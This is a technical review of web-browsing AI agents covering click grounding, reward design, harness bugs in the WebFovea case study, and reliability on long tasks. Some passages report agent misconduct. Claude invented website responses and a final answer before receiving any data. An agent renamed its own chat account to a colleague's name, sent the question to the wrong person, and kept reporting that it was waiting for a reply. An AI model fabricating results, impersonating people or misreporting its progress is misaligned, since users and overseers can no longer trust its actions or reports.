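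UGround also made screenshots competitive with HTML on recorded web tasks. These tasks are usually scored by element accuracy, the share of steps on which the agent selects the recorded element. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o with UGround reached 46% to 48% on the three Mind2Web test sets, while SeeAct, using GPT-4V and textual choices, reached 38% to 46%. The largest gain, eight points, was on unfamiliar websites. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4o being a newer planner.

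*UI-TARS* (2025) describes a move from separate modules to one "native" agent model that handles perception, reasoning and grounding. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises UI-TARS's training as pre-training on interface data and fine-tuning on reasoning about tasks. A single model can go directly from the screenshot to the action, with no second model that might misinterpret a description. It can still return an action that doesn't match its reasoning, as MolmoWeb sometimes did.

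### Avenir-Web: trying another route when a click fails

Each grounding method fails on different pages, so an agent can keep several and switch between them. *Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls its version a "mixture of grounding experts". The experts are alternative procedures in the harness, most of which use general-purpose models.

For an ordinary click, Avenir-Web's main model receives an image of the viewport with identifiers drawn over the controls and returns a point. This usually takes one call to the model, and it works inside iframes because the model treats the whole viewport as one image. If the page doesn't respond, the harness uses the page's structure to find the intended element.

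Typing has a longer series of fallbacks. The agent first clicks the predicted point and types. If the text doesn't appear as expected, the harness targets the input element through the DOM. If that also fails, it ranks all the input fields on the page by closeness to the original point or similarity in meaning, and asks a language model to choose if the right field is still unclear.

For dropdowns, the harness reverses the order and first tries to set the value with a script, because the operating system may draw an open menu outside the page, where clicks at page coordinates often cannot reach it. If the script fails, the harness searches the selectable elements for the option that best matches the intended one.

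Avenir-Web completed 53.7% of the 300 live tasks in Online-Mind2Web with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main model. SeeAct, which used the older GPT-4o, completed 30.0%. When Li and colleagues ran Avenir-Web with Qwen-3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, it completed 25.7%. The choice of model therefore accounts for much of Avenir-Web's lead, and the agent's planning and memory components probably account for some of the rest.

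To isolate the components, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time on 50 tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 48% |
| Without the task checklist | 44% |
| Without the mixture of grounding methods | 40% |
| Without plans based on online guides | 36% |

Without the mixture, the agent completed four fewer of the 50 tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to small controls that a purely visual model misinterprets. That is plausible, but a four-task difference could easily be chance, especially since the model that judged success agreed with people about 86% of the time. The test also doesn't show which of the fallbacks helped.

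### Plug-in decision heads: scoring the boxes directly

When an agent writes click(12), most of that text encodes a choice from two short lists, the action types and the numbered boxes. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) read that choice from the model's internal state before the model writes anything.

A language model first processes its entire input, a stage called the prefill. This produces a list of numbers, or vector, for each piece of text and each small patch of the screenshot. Gan and colleagues added three small networks, called heads, that take these vectors as input. One head assigns a probability to each of 11 action types. Another scores the numbered boxes:

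*s* = (A*v*) · (B*u*) / √512

Here *v* is the average of the vectors for the patches that the box touches, and *u* is a summary of the whole input, including the goal and the page. Training sets the matrices A and B so that the right box gets a high score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The third head either picks text from options taken from the goal and the page or picks WRITE, which leaves the wording to the language model.

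The confidence in the whole action is the product of the probabilities. Suppose the heads give "click" a probability of 0.96 and box 12 a probability of 0.80. A click needs no text, so the confidence is 0.96 × 0.80 ≈ 0.77. The harness clicks box 12 at once if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.9, the model writes out its action in the usual way, reusing the prefill.

Gan and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on about 213,000 web steps. They then froze the models and trained only the heads, which add about 0.1% to the parameter count. The table gives results for the smaller model on two sets of recorded steps and on MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial tasks.

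| Test | Model alone | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new websites (steps) | 40.9% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| GUIAct, multi-step tasks (steps) | 56.1% | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| MiniWoB++ (whole tasks) | 53.3% | 53.1% | 52.5% |

The improvement on Mind2Web came mostly from typing and dropdown selection. At the 0.5 threshold, success on click steps went from 45.8% to 46.0%. Typing rose from 24.2% to 33.3%, and selecting from a dropdown rose from 14.8% to 39.8%, though only 72 steps involved a dropdown. The language model had to work out which listed options belonged to which dropdown and copy the text exactly, while the heads scored only the options of the chosen dropdown.

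On 174 WebArena tasks, adding the heads raised the smaller model's success rate from 12.5% to 13.8% and the larger model's from 13.6% to 14.6%, a gain of about two tasks each. The whole gain came from 47 tasks that used the same wording templates as tasks in the training data. On the other 127, the smaller model did slightly worse with the heads, and the larger model's success rate did not change.

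The saving in computation is better established. On WebArena, the smaller model generated 3.1 tokens per step instead of 7.4. On MiniWoB++, its time per step fell by about 28%, from 0.234 to 0.168 seconds. The saving is larger for an agent that writes out its reasoning, because the agent also skips the reasoning when the head is confident. In one such test, the time fell from 1.56 to 0.70 seconds and success stayed about the same.

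Training the heads and the language model together improved the heads but lowered the model's own step success by up to 4.9 points, so Gan and colleagues froze the model. They also found that averaging the patches in each box did better on four of five test sets than finding the single most relevant patch and selecting the smallest box around it. Adding up the relevance of all the patches in a box failed because, in 82% of Mind2Web steps, a larger candidate enclosed the right one and so had at least as high a total.

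The method needs numbered boxes, and in the recorded tests in the table, those boxes always included the correct element. The method may also have trouble telling very small controls apart. Each patch covers 32 × 32 pixels of the resized screenshot, and a box smaller than a patch gets the vector of the patch that contains it, so two tiny checkboxes inside one patch would receive identical scores.

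### What counts as a hit

Suppose the booking site has a search button 160 pixels wide and 48 high, with its top left corner at (600, 400) and its centre at (680, 424). It also has a filter checkbox 16 pixels wide and 16 high, with its top left corner at (100, 500) and its centre at (108, 508). The model clicks 15 pixels to the right of each centre.

| Target | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Click | Result |
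|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search button | 600–760 | 400–448 | (695, 424) | Hit |
| Checkbox | 100–116 | 500–516 | (123, 508) | Miss by 7 pixels |

A click can land up to 80 pixels to either side of the button's centre and still hit it, but only 8 pixels to either side of the checkbox's. Point-in-box accuracy accounts for this difference, unlike average distance from the centre. For example, if two models each click ten such checkboxes, one might hit nine at the exact centre and miss the tenth by 300 pixels, for an average error of 30 pixels. The other might click 15 pixels too far right every time and miss all ten, with an average error of only 15 pixels.

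Point-in-box accuracy depends on where the annotator drew the box. On many sites, clicking the words beside a checkbox also ticks it, so if the box covered only the square, some clicks that work would be scored as misses. The metric also covers only the choice of point, and a harness can still make an error when it executes the click.

Element accuracy requires no geometry, but it depends on a recording of one person's route through the task. An agent that opens the calendar before entering the city may be marked wrong for a sensible choice. SeeAct with textual choices completed 3.3% of the 90 tasks when every step had to match the recording, but 37.8% on the live sites.

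### Training a model to land inside the box

SeeClick and UGround learned by supervised training, which makes a model more likely to give the correct answer supplied with each example. For UGround, that answer is a single point, the element's centre. If an example gives the search button's centre as (680, 424), training makes the model less likely to output (695, 424), even though clicking either point would press the button. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) avoids this by training a model to predict the whole region where a click would work.

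Reinforcement learning takes a different approach, letting the model try several answers and rewarding the ones that work. In GUI-R1, Luo and colleagues give a click a reward of 1 if it lands inside the target's box and 0 if it does not, with separate rewards for the action type and any typed text. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same example:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

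The reward for attempt *i* is *rᵢ*, and *Aᵢ* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of five clicks hit the target, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so *Aᵢ* is +1.22 for each hit and −0.82 for each miss. If all five miss, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing about which click was closest. Luo and colleagues therefore removed examples that an existing model solved in all or none of ten attempts.

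They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 3,000 of the remaining examples. It reached 80.1% on ScreenSpot, compared with 63.6% for supervised training on the same examples. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning because it went through the examples nine times, while supervised training went through them once.

A graded reward can provide a signal even when every click misses. *GUI-G2* (2025) uses a reward that falls smoothly with distance from the element's centre, at a rate that depends on the element's size. Clicking 15 pixels off-centre therefore lowers the reward more for a checkbox than for a wide button.

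Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFactory*, extended the GUI-R1 reward to web tasks that end with an answer to a question. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on ten synthetic websites, using this reward for each step:

*R* = 0.2 × *R*(format) + 0.8 × *R*(accuracy)

The format reward checks that the reply has the required structure, including valid fields and a known action type. The accuracy reward is 0 if the action type is wrong. If the type is right, it depends on the action:

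| Action | Accuracy reward is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Click | The point is inside the target's box |
| Type or scroll | The text or direction matches the reference closely enough (F1 of at least 0.5) |
| Final answer | The answer matches any accepted answer to the same standard |
| Drag | The drag is within a set distance of the reference |

The F1 score measures how many words two texts share. A correctly formatted click therefore earns 1.0 if it hits and 0.2 if it misses.

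The paper's appendix adds a "distance tolerance" of 140 pixels from the element's centre for clicks, but doesn't explain how it combines with the box test. If either condition is enough, the accepted area is about 240 times that of the 16-pixel checkbox, so the stray click at (123, 508) earns the full reward, as does a click on another checkbox 100 pixels away. If a click must meet both conditions, the tolerance has no effect on small controls and rejects valid clicks near the ends of a long search bar.

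Fan and colleagues did not test different rewards systematically, so the effect of the tolerance is unknown. On GUI-Act-Web, a public test of web steps, their agent grounded 82.1% of its actions correctly, against 87.4% for GUI-R1. But it had a higher step success rate, 84.2% against 76.3%, and completed more tasks on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking, 53.4% against 37.0%. A lenient click reward could explain the weaker grounding, but the two agents' training data also differed.

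### Ten identical "Add" buttons

A click can land on the wrong element because the planner's description is ambiguous. Suppose a shop page shows ten products, each with an "Add" button, and the user wants the seventh. If the planner writes only "click Add", a locator may return the exact centre of the third button. More precise coordinates would not help, because the description fits all ten buttons. A point-in-box test records both this error and a click one pixel outside the seventh button as misses.

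Developers can separate the two problems by recording what the click hit. A click in the empty space beside the right button is a localisation error, while a click in the middle of another product's button points to ambiguity or a wrong choice. Giving a person the description and screenshot, as in SeeAct's oracle grounding, helps distinguish ambiguity from a wrong choice. If the person can't tell which button the description refers to, the description is at fault.

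The planner can fix an ambiguous description by adding context, such as "the Add button under the blue kettle". Gou and colleagues included such references in UGround's training and consider them harder than simple positional ones, because the locator must also identify which product a button belongs to. In a text view, the harness can also help by keeping each product and its button together.

Scoring the boxes has an advantage here over predicting a single pair of coordinates, because the scores can show when the choice is uncertain. If the ten buttons look equally likely, each gets a probability of about 0.1, far below either of Gan and colleagues' thresholds. Their system would then ask the language model to write an action, but the model might only guess. A harness could respond to the low probabilities by requesting a fuller description.

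### Grounding scores in late 2026

Ordinary interfaces are now a fairly easy test. In October 2026, Wang and Huang reported 92.1% accuracy on ScreenSpot for a model with 9 billion parameters, and 94.1% on ScreenSpot-V2, which corrects labelling errors in the original. At 94.1% per click, ten independent clicks would all succeed about 54% of the time.

The same model scored 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes as 1,555 tasks on dense screens of up to 5120 × 2880 pixels, with much smaller targets. Scores have risen faster on ScreenSpot-Pro than on ScreenSpot. A 3-billion-parameter model in *GUI-G1* (2025) scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the newer, larger model gained about 2 points on the first and 18 on the second. Both are small specialised models, and their scores are not an upper limit for the largest general models.

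ScreenSpot-Pro uses professional desktop software, so its results apply more to design tools and complex dashboards in the browser than to a typical booking form. Icons have been especially difficult to locate. In 2025, the 7-billion-parameter version of GUI-R1 found 49.4% of text targets in the test's software development programs but only 4.8% of the icons.

On everyday websites, deciding what to click may now cause more errors than finding it on the page. Zhang and colleagues' separately trained models chose the right element 88.3% of the time when given the correct instruction for the step. When their own planner wrote the instruction, element accuracy on Mind2Web was 42% to 46%. Planning mistakes don't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different sets of steps and element accuracy counts some valid alternatives as errors, but the gap is too large to close only by locating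 elements more accurately.

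## Carrying out the action and reporting what changed

Even when a model chooses the right button and returns its exact centre, the step can fail because the harness misreads the reply or clicks somewhere else. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) documents many such failures. The agent, also called WebFovea, works from screenshots and coordinates. Han, an independent researcher, built it for the WebRetriever Challenge, where it came second in a competition between agents that look up answers on live websites. Han used the same model throughout, Claude Opus 4.6, and improved the harness around it.

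Han divides each step into four stages. Parsing turns the model's written reply into an action, execution performs it on the page, feedback reports the result to the model, and observation supplies the next view. A fault at any stage can look like poor reasoning. For example, an agent that keeps retyping a search term may seem confused when its keystrokes are going to the wrong element.

### Reading the model's reply

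The prompt's instructions were to write one thought and one action. Sometimes Claude also wrote the rest of the task, including invented website responses and a final answer. In one run, the harness submitted such an answer at step 1, before Claude had received any data. Han's parser now keeps only the first thought and action.

Claude also sometimes ended its reply with a special marker used to separate turns in a conversation, and the harness typed the marker into the page. In one task, the agent had to find the June 2022 consumer price index on a statistics site. It typed a search term with the marker attached, and the site's filter found no matches. The model worked out the cause in its written reasoning, but the history it read at every step still contained its earlier replies with their markers, and it kept producing the marker until it ran out of steps.

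Markers appeared in 15 of Han's 305 local runs. Han could score 13 of these, and one succeeded (7.7%), compared with 41.7% of the clean runs. The markers may not have caused all the failures, because a run that is already going badly lasts longer and gives a marker more chances to appear. Han checked the repair, which deletes the markers, by replaying 7,705 recorded steps. The repair changed all 551 contaminated steps and none of the other 7,154.

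### Scaling a click back to the page

Han's first full run contained 1,312 clicks on 1920 × 1080 pixel pages, and none landed to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. The API the harness used to call Claude was shrinking each screenshot to about 1440 × 810 before the model received it. The model returned positions in the smaller image, and the harness, whose code came from an agent written for a different model, used them almost unchanged on the full-size page.

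The correct conversion multiplies both coordinates by 1920/1440, or 4/3. On a film search page, the model chose the "Movie" option at (284, 396) in the smaller image:

*x* = 284 × 4/3 ≈ 379

*y* = 396 × 4/3 = 528

Without the conversion, the click lands about 163 pixels from the target. The error grows with distance from the top left corner. A click meant for a button at (80, 40) lands at (60, 30), which may still hit it, while a click meant for a button at (1600, 900) lands at (1200, 675), 459 pixels away. A developer who sees some clicks work and others fail could easily blame the model for giving the wrong coordinates.

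Han's harness itself now shrinks the screenshot to at most 1440 × 810 before sending it, then scales each point by the ratio between the real viewport and the sent image. On a real page, clicks on three targets missed by 122 to 189 pixels before the fix and landed within 5 pixels after it.

Other developers are likely to have the same problem. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. It also warns that Mac screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the screen's coordinates. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, standard models receive a 1920 × 1080 screenshot shrunk to 1456 × 819, while high-resolution models receive it at full size. Changing the model can therefore bring the error back. Developers can set the API to reject oversized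 images so that the problem doesn't go unnoticed.

Another approach is to make positions independent of image size. The agents in *BrowserForge* (2026), a system for collecting web-agent training data, return both coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. The "Movie" option would be at (197, 489), which the harness would convert to (378, 528) on the full-size page.

Han measured the effect of the repair by running an older and a newer version of WebFovea on the same 24 tasks. The older version succeeded on 8 tasks, and the newer version succeeded on those 8 and 12 others. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%.

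Chance is unlikely to explain 12 improvements and no losses, but the newer version contained other changes too, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the coordinate repair. Han credits the repair with most of it because misplaced clicks had kept tasks looping until they reached the step limit. The older version's score was probably too high, since it could jump straight to any web address and the newer one could not.

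### Controls that need special handling

**Native dropdowns.** Screenshots don't show the open list of a built-in dropdown because it lies outside the page. In one task, Claude clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. Han added an action that takes a point and the name of an option, finds the dropdown at that point and sets the option directly. The harness looks for an exact match, then for a near match such as "Viet Nam" for "Vietnam", and finally for an option that contains the requested text. This last rule could select the wrong option, such as "Nigeria" for "Niger" if the list has no Niger. *ScaleCUA* (2025) instead draws a simulated menu into the screenshot.

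*Building Browser Agents* notes that custom dropdowns may not respond to the standard selection command, so the agent has to click the menu open and then click an option. Hwang and colleagues made this a fixed routine. The harness opens the menu, compares that part of the page before and after to find the new options, and asks the model to pick one by number. When they removed this and their other multi-step routines, success on 165 WebArena tasks fell from 58.8% to 49.1%, and it fell by 20 points on the site with the most complex forms and filter menus.

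**Date fields.** A built-in date field stores 12 June 2027 as 2027-06-12, whatever format it displays. WebFovea's text-entry action converts the date to that form. A pop-up calendar needs a series of clicks instead. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built test sites that can present the same booking task with six kinds of date control. They have not published separate scores for each control, so the benchmark does not yet show how much the choice of control affects an agent's performance.

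Keystrokes go to the element that has focus, which is the one selected for typing. If the click before typing slightly misses the text box, the text goes to another element or nowhere. In 15 of Han's 70 development tasks, the model entered the same text more than once. Han combined the steps into one action that focuses the box at the given point, clears it, types the text and reads back the result. The action sends real keystrokes so that suggestion lists still open, such as the one offering two Lisbons on the hotel site.

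Han also found that, contrary to the prompt, the code never pressed Enter when the text ended with a line break. Of 356 typing actions, 79 relied on that keypress. Fixing this and adding the combined action raised success from 2 to 4 of 10 tasks and cut steps by 12%. Han had expected fewer repeated entries, but there were still six, so the new action may have helped in some other way.

**Embedded frames.** Clicks sent to a screen position sometimes had no effect on charts and document viewers inside iframes. In a scripted test, three such clicks near the bottom of the viewport did nothing, while one sent through the iframe's DOM worked. WebFovea now tries a DOM click if it detects no change after an ordinary click. This let it select Bolivia on a dashboard of country scores and finish a task that no earlier version had solved. The method depends on detecting changes reliably, because if the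 harness misses the effect of the first click, the second could undo it, for instance by unticking a checkbox.

Some charts show a number only in a tooltip that appears while the pointer rests on them, as with Bolivia's score. The code Han started from could already hover, but its prompt didn't list hovering as an action. Once the prompt listed it, the agent solved four of five tasks that needed it, up from none. The same version included the coordinate repair, which probably also helped.

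**Pages that are still loading.** Han replaced a fixed three-second wait with one that ends when the page settles, after at least one second and at most eight. Playwright, a common library for controlling browsers, checks individual elements instead. According to its *Auto-waiting* documentation, Playwright waits to click an element until it is visible, still, enabled and not covered by anything else, and reports an error if that takes too long. These checks require a specific element, so a harness that clicks a screen position needs its own way to wait.

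### Detecting whether anything changed

WebFovea's harness records a "fingerprint" of the page before and after every action: its address, title, number of DOM nodes, text length, scroll position and focused element. If the two fingerprints match, the harness tells the model that the action had no detectable effect, which element was under the click and whether that element is clickable. Comparing screenshots would be simpler, but a ticking clock or rotating banner would then count as a change after every action.

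A fingerprint can miss a real change. Suppose a click on the hotel site switches to the refundable rate, and the total goes from €118 to €134. The length of the text stays the same, and the other measurements may too. Han had this problem with chart tooltips. After hovers and clicks on graphics, the harness now also compares a hash, a short code computed from the text. This still doesn't detect changes painted on a canvas.

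The first version also left out iframes, so when a click inside one worked, the harness reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned the action. Han added the iframe's own fingerprint. Han also had to stop counting the focus moving into an iframe as a change, because every click on an iframe causes that and would have looked successful.

An unrelated change can also make a failed action look successful. If a cookie notice opens just after a click misses its button, the two fingerprints differ. Checks designed for each type of action are more informative. Li and colleagues, like Han, read typed text back from the browser. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that also reports whether a click opened a new page or tab, and whether a scroll moved the page.

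### Why "nothing changed" did not stop the repetition

Han tested the notes on ten tasks in which the agent had been repeating itself. The agent completed none of them with or without the notes, and used 400 steps in total in both cases. The model's written thoughts referred to the notes, but it kept repeating the same action.

Yang and colleagues found a clear benefit from similar messages. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on live websites, both with and without the messages. Without them, the model scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager, 8.0 lower on Online-Mind2Web and 6.6 lower on DeepShop.

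Training could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' model was trained with the messages and rewarded for completing tasks, whereas Han gave notes to a model that was already trained. Han also tested only tasks on which the agent was already stuck, and learning that a click has failed doesn't help the agent much if it has no other action that works.

The problem is common in at least some small models. *BrowserForge* examined 100 runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent and classed 29 as click loops, in which the agent clicked the same point at least four times and the page didn't change. It attributes the loops to a missing feedback signal. Han's test suggests that supplying the signal may not be enough for a model that hasn't learned to use it.

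Han also tried ending a task after six steps without a change. The rule rescued no tasks and stopped one that would have succeeded, so Han removed it. WebFovea instead limits certain actions in code. For example, it allows two reloads and 15 returns to the previous page per task. When the agent exceeds a limit, the harness blocks the action and returns the reason. Ordinary clicks are subject only to the overall limits of 80 steps and 30 minutes, so an agent can still waste much of a task clicking one button.

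### Getting the right information into view

On long pages, the model may scroll many times without finding the value it needs. Han added a search action that works like the browser's Ctrl+F and scrolls to the next match. One task that had failed after 40 steps then succeeded in 12. The action does not return any text, so the model still has to read the answer from the screenshot.

A second tool returns text from the DOM so the model can check numbers it has read from the screenshot. Some sites disguise their digits by storing unusual characters that only the site's own font draws as numbers. These digits are readable only in the screenshot, so the tool replaces each disguised character with a question mark. In a test on six tasks, the agent used the tool in five, but this did not lead it to solve any of them. The agent often searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124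 elements.

### From 31 to 57 points with the same model

The organisers ran each of Han's four submissions on 100 hidden tasks.

| Date (2026) | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31.0 | Coordinate scaling, dropdown selection, hovering |
| 31 August | 41.0 | Text search, better sharing of tasks between parallel workers |
| 1 September | 46.0 | Marker removal, combined text entry, pressing Enter |
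| 2 September | 57.0 | Clicks through the iframe's DOM, 80-step limit, retries of failed model calls |

With 100 tasks, luck typically moves a score in this range by about 5 points. The 26-point rise is much too large to be luck, but the gain between the second and third submissions could be. Some of the improvement was also unrelated to clicks. The first submission ran out of time after 79 tasks, and Han estimates that about 7 of the next 10 points came from finishing more tasks.

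It is hard to say which repairs other developers should copy, for several reasons. One person built the agent, chose the tests and interpreted the results. All the results come from one model, and the stray markers and the image shrinking are partly specific to that model and its API. Every submission combined several changes and ran only once, on live sites that can change from day to day. The tests of single components used between 1 and 24 tasks. Han never submitted the original code, so there is no score on the hidden tasks for the model without repairs, though it solved none of ten tasks in a local test.

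### Harness effects in other studies

Emelyanov and colleagues ran 24 combinations of model and harness on 152 tasks, using six imitation Russian-language sites. The sites log events such as adding an item to the basket, and a program checks the log to decide whether the agent succeeded.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.2% with OpenHands | 82.2% with OpenManus |
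| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.2% with OpenManus | 79.6% with Ouroboros |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.4% with OpenHands | 78.9% with Browser Use |

OpenManus was the best harness for Gemini and the worst for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a developer cannot assume that a harness that works well with one model will suit another. Each combination ran only once, but a gap of 20 points or more means a difference of at least about 30 tasks. The harnesses also differ in what they show the model. For example, OpenHands sends only text, while OpenManus also sends Gemini a screenshot. The scores therefore reflect the whole harness, not just how it carries out actions and reports the results.

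Hwang and colleagues found an even larger gap on 165 WebArena tasks. The same open model completed 19.4% of them in a minimal harness and 58.8% in theirs. However, they were testing their own system, which had explored the sites beforehand.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes from WebArena results that a score reflects the model and harness together. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that most comparisons of coding-agent harnesses don't include a repeat run to measure how much scores vary when nothing changes. It also found that the better harness depended on the model.

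### Finding the stage that broke

A developer can only locate a fault if the harness keeps, for every step, the model's raw reply, the action it extracted, the screenshot exactly as sent, the state of the page before and after, and the feedback message. Failures can also be provoked on purpose. *StressWeb* (2026) makes clicks and text entry fail at random and interrupts tasks with pop-ups. For a step that went wrong, the developer can then work through these checks in order:

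1. Compare the raw reply with the extracted action. Added markers, missing text or a second action point to parsing.
2. Draw the executed click on the full-size page. If clicks fall short by more and more towards the bottom right, the coordinate scaling is wrong. If the scaling is right, a near miss on a small control is a grounding error, and a click in the middle of the wrong control suggests an ambiguous description or a bad choice.
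3. Read the control's state directly from the browser. If the click hit the right place and nothing happened, execution failed. Likely causes are lost focus, a covering element, an iframe, a native menu or a page that was still loading.
4. Compare the feedback message with the actual state of the page. If the action worked and the message reported no change, or the reverse, the fault is in the feedback.
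5. Look at the next screenshot at the size the model received. If a person cannot find or read the necessary information there, and the harness did not supply it as text, the fault is in the observation.
6. If the step passes all these checks, examine the model's decision.

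## Completing tasks that take many steps

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail more than half of its long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *pᵗ*. With 98% accuracy over 40 steps, that gives

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the task length *H* at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

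*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is about 34 steps at 98% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so a small gain on a single-step test can make a large difference on a long task.

### How recovery changes the estimate

Agents do recover from some errors. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting harm, only the rest count against it:

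success = (1 − 0.02 × (1 − *r*))⁴⁰

Repairing a third of the errors raises success from 45% to 58%. Repairing half raises it to 67%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 92%.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked errors in recorded runs and checked whether the agent later corrected them without help. SeeAct, running on GPT-5, recovered from about a third of its errors on live websites (66 of 201). Agents doing desktop and browser tasks in OSWorld recovered from 55% of theirs. The web recordings had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some recoveries. However, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports similar figures for WebArena. An agent that chose one step at a time recovered from 36% of its departures from a human's route, and one that planned the whole task in advance recovered from 31%.

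Correcting mistakes also uses up steps. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3. It typed "SEA" there, noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8.

### Why errors are not independent

One error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

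Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Many current web agents reason first, so the effect may be weaker for them. But it has not disappeared, because Han's agent kept typing a stray marker that it could see in its own earlier replies.

An early error can also persist because the agent never checks it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that caused the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw something that contradicted the error before the run ended, but they rarely acted on it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question through a company chat site. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining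 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Errors also cluster in difficult tasks, which makes the simple formula too pessimistic. Suppose step accuracy is 99.9% on half the tasks and 96.1% on the other half, which still averages 98%. Over 40 steps, the agent completes 96% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Average step accuracy alone therefore cannot reliably predict task success.

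### Half-hour tasks on live websites

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks on the live web. They paid 248 people to label tasks in their own browsing histories, then used a language model to combine related tasks into longer ones. They also wrote 30 tasks themselves and generated another 80 from examples. One task is to make a spreadsheet of ten New York knee surgeons and leave each surgeon's profile page open in a tab.

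Each task has a list of about six requirements, and a model judge checks them one by one. The table shows how often two agents met every requirement within 100 steps.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (45) | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| Medium (46) | 71.7% | 58.7% |
| Hard (109) | 11.0% | 3.7% |
| All (200) | 44.5% | 33.5% |

Jang and colleagues published these results in April 2026, and newer models probably score higher. The drop from easy to hard tasks is still informative because the model and harness stayed the same.

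A 100-step run with Opus took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50. Opus reached the 100-step limit on 39% of the tasks, often because it kept researching and never started the document the user wanted. Doubling the limit to 200 steps let it finish considerably more tasks, but runs could then last an hour. The extra steps did not help the smaller Qwen 3.5 model. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped too early, writing a detailed plan and then quitting after a few steps. Both Opus and GPT-5.4 got stuck on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning visits to all 30 major league baseball stadiums. They could spend the whole run collecting schedules and never get to the flights or hotels.

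GPT-5.4 saved time by returning about two actions per model call, such as typing a query and pressing Enter, while Opus always returned one. But when a model returns several actions at once, the agent carries out the later ones without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

### Checklists and memory

A checklist keeps unfinished parts of the task in front of the model. Take an example from *ColorAgent* (2025), which describes an agent for operating devices: find a phone's price in three shopping apps and put the cheapest in the basket. A harness could handle it as follows:

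1. Before the first action, the model splits the instruction into four items, one for each price and one for the basket.
2. After each step, the model marks finished items and writes down what it found, such as "shop A: €640".
3. The harness includes the current list in every prompt.
4. The agent may finish only when no item is open.

Updating the checklist takes either an extra model call per step or a longer reply. The model can also tick an item wrongly, and it probably won't return to that item afterwards. The measured benefit is uncertain, since Avenir-Web completed two fewer of 50 tasks without its checklist, a difference that could easily be chance.

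Hwang and colleagues put a check at the end of the task. When their agent chooses to finish, a separate model call must either produce the final answer or report that the task is incomplete, in which case the agent has to choose another action. This addresses the common problem of agents stopping too early. In *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several pages or sites, agents did this in 40 of 100 failures that the researchers examined.

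Long runs also require shortening the history, which would otherwise exceed the model's input limit. Agents usually replace older steps with a summary, but the summary may leave out something important. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compared failed runs with and without particular summary errors. When a summary omitted critical information, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work, which on a real site could mean sending a hotel the same enquiry twice. When a summary distorted the goal or a constraint, the agent was 10.5 percentage points more likely to commit to something without checking it. These are correlations, so other differences between the runs may explain part of them.

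Hwang and colleagues' harness also keeps a memory of each website, which it builds before the agent attempts any task. A program starts at the homepage and clicks each new element. If a click opens another page, the program adds it to a list of pages to explore, and if a click opens a menu, the program records the menu's contents. In a list of similar products, it explores only one. A model then writes short summaries of what the program found. When a task begins, the agent can pick useful pages from this memory as bookmarks, and it can see what closed menus contain.

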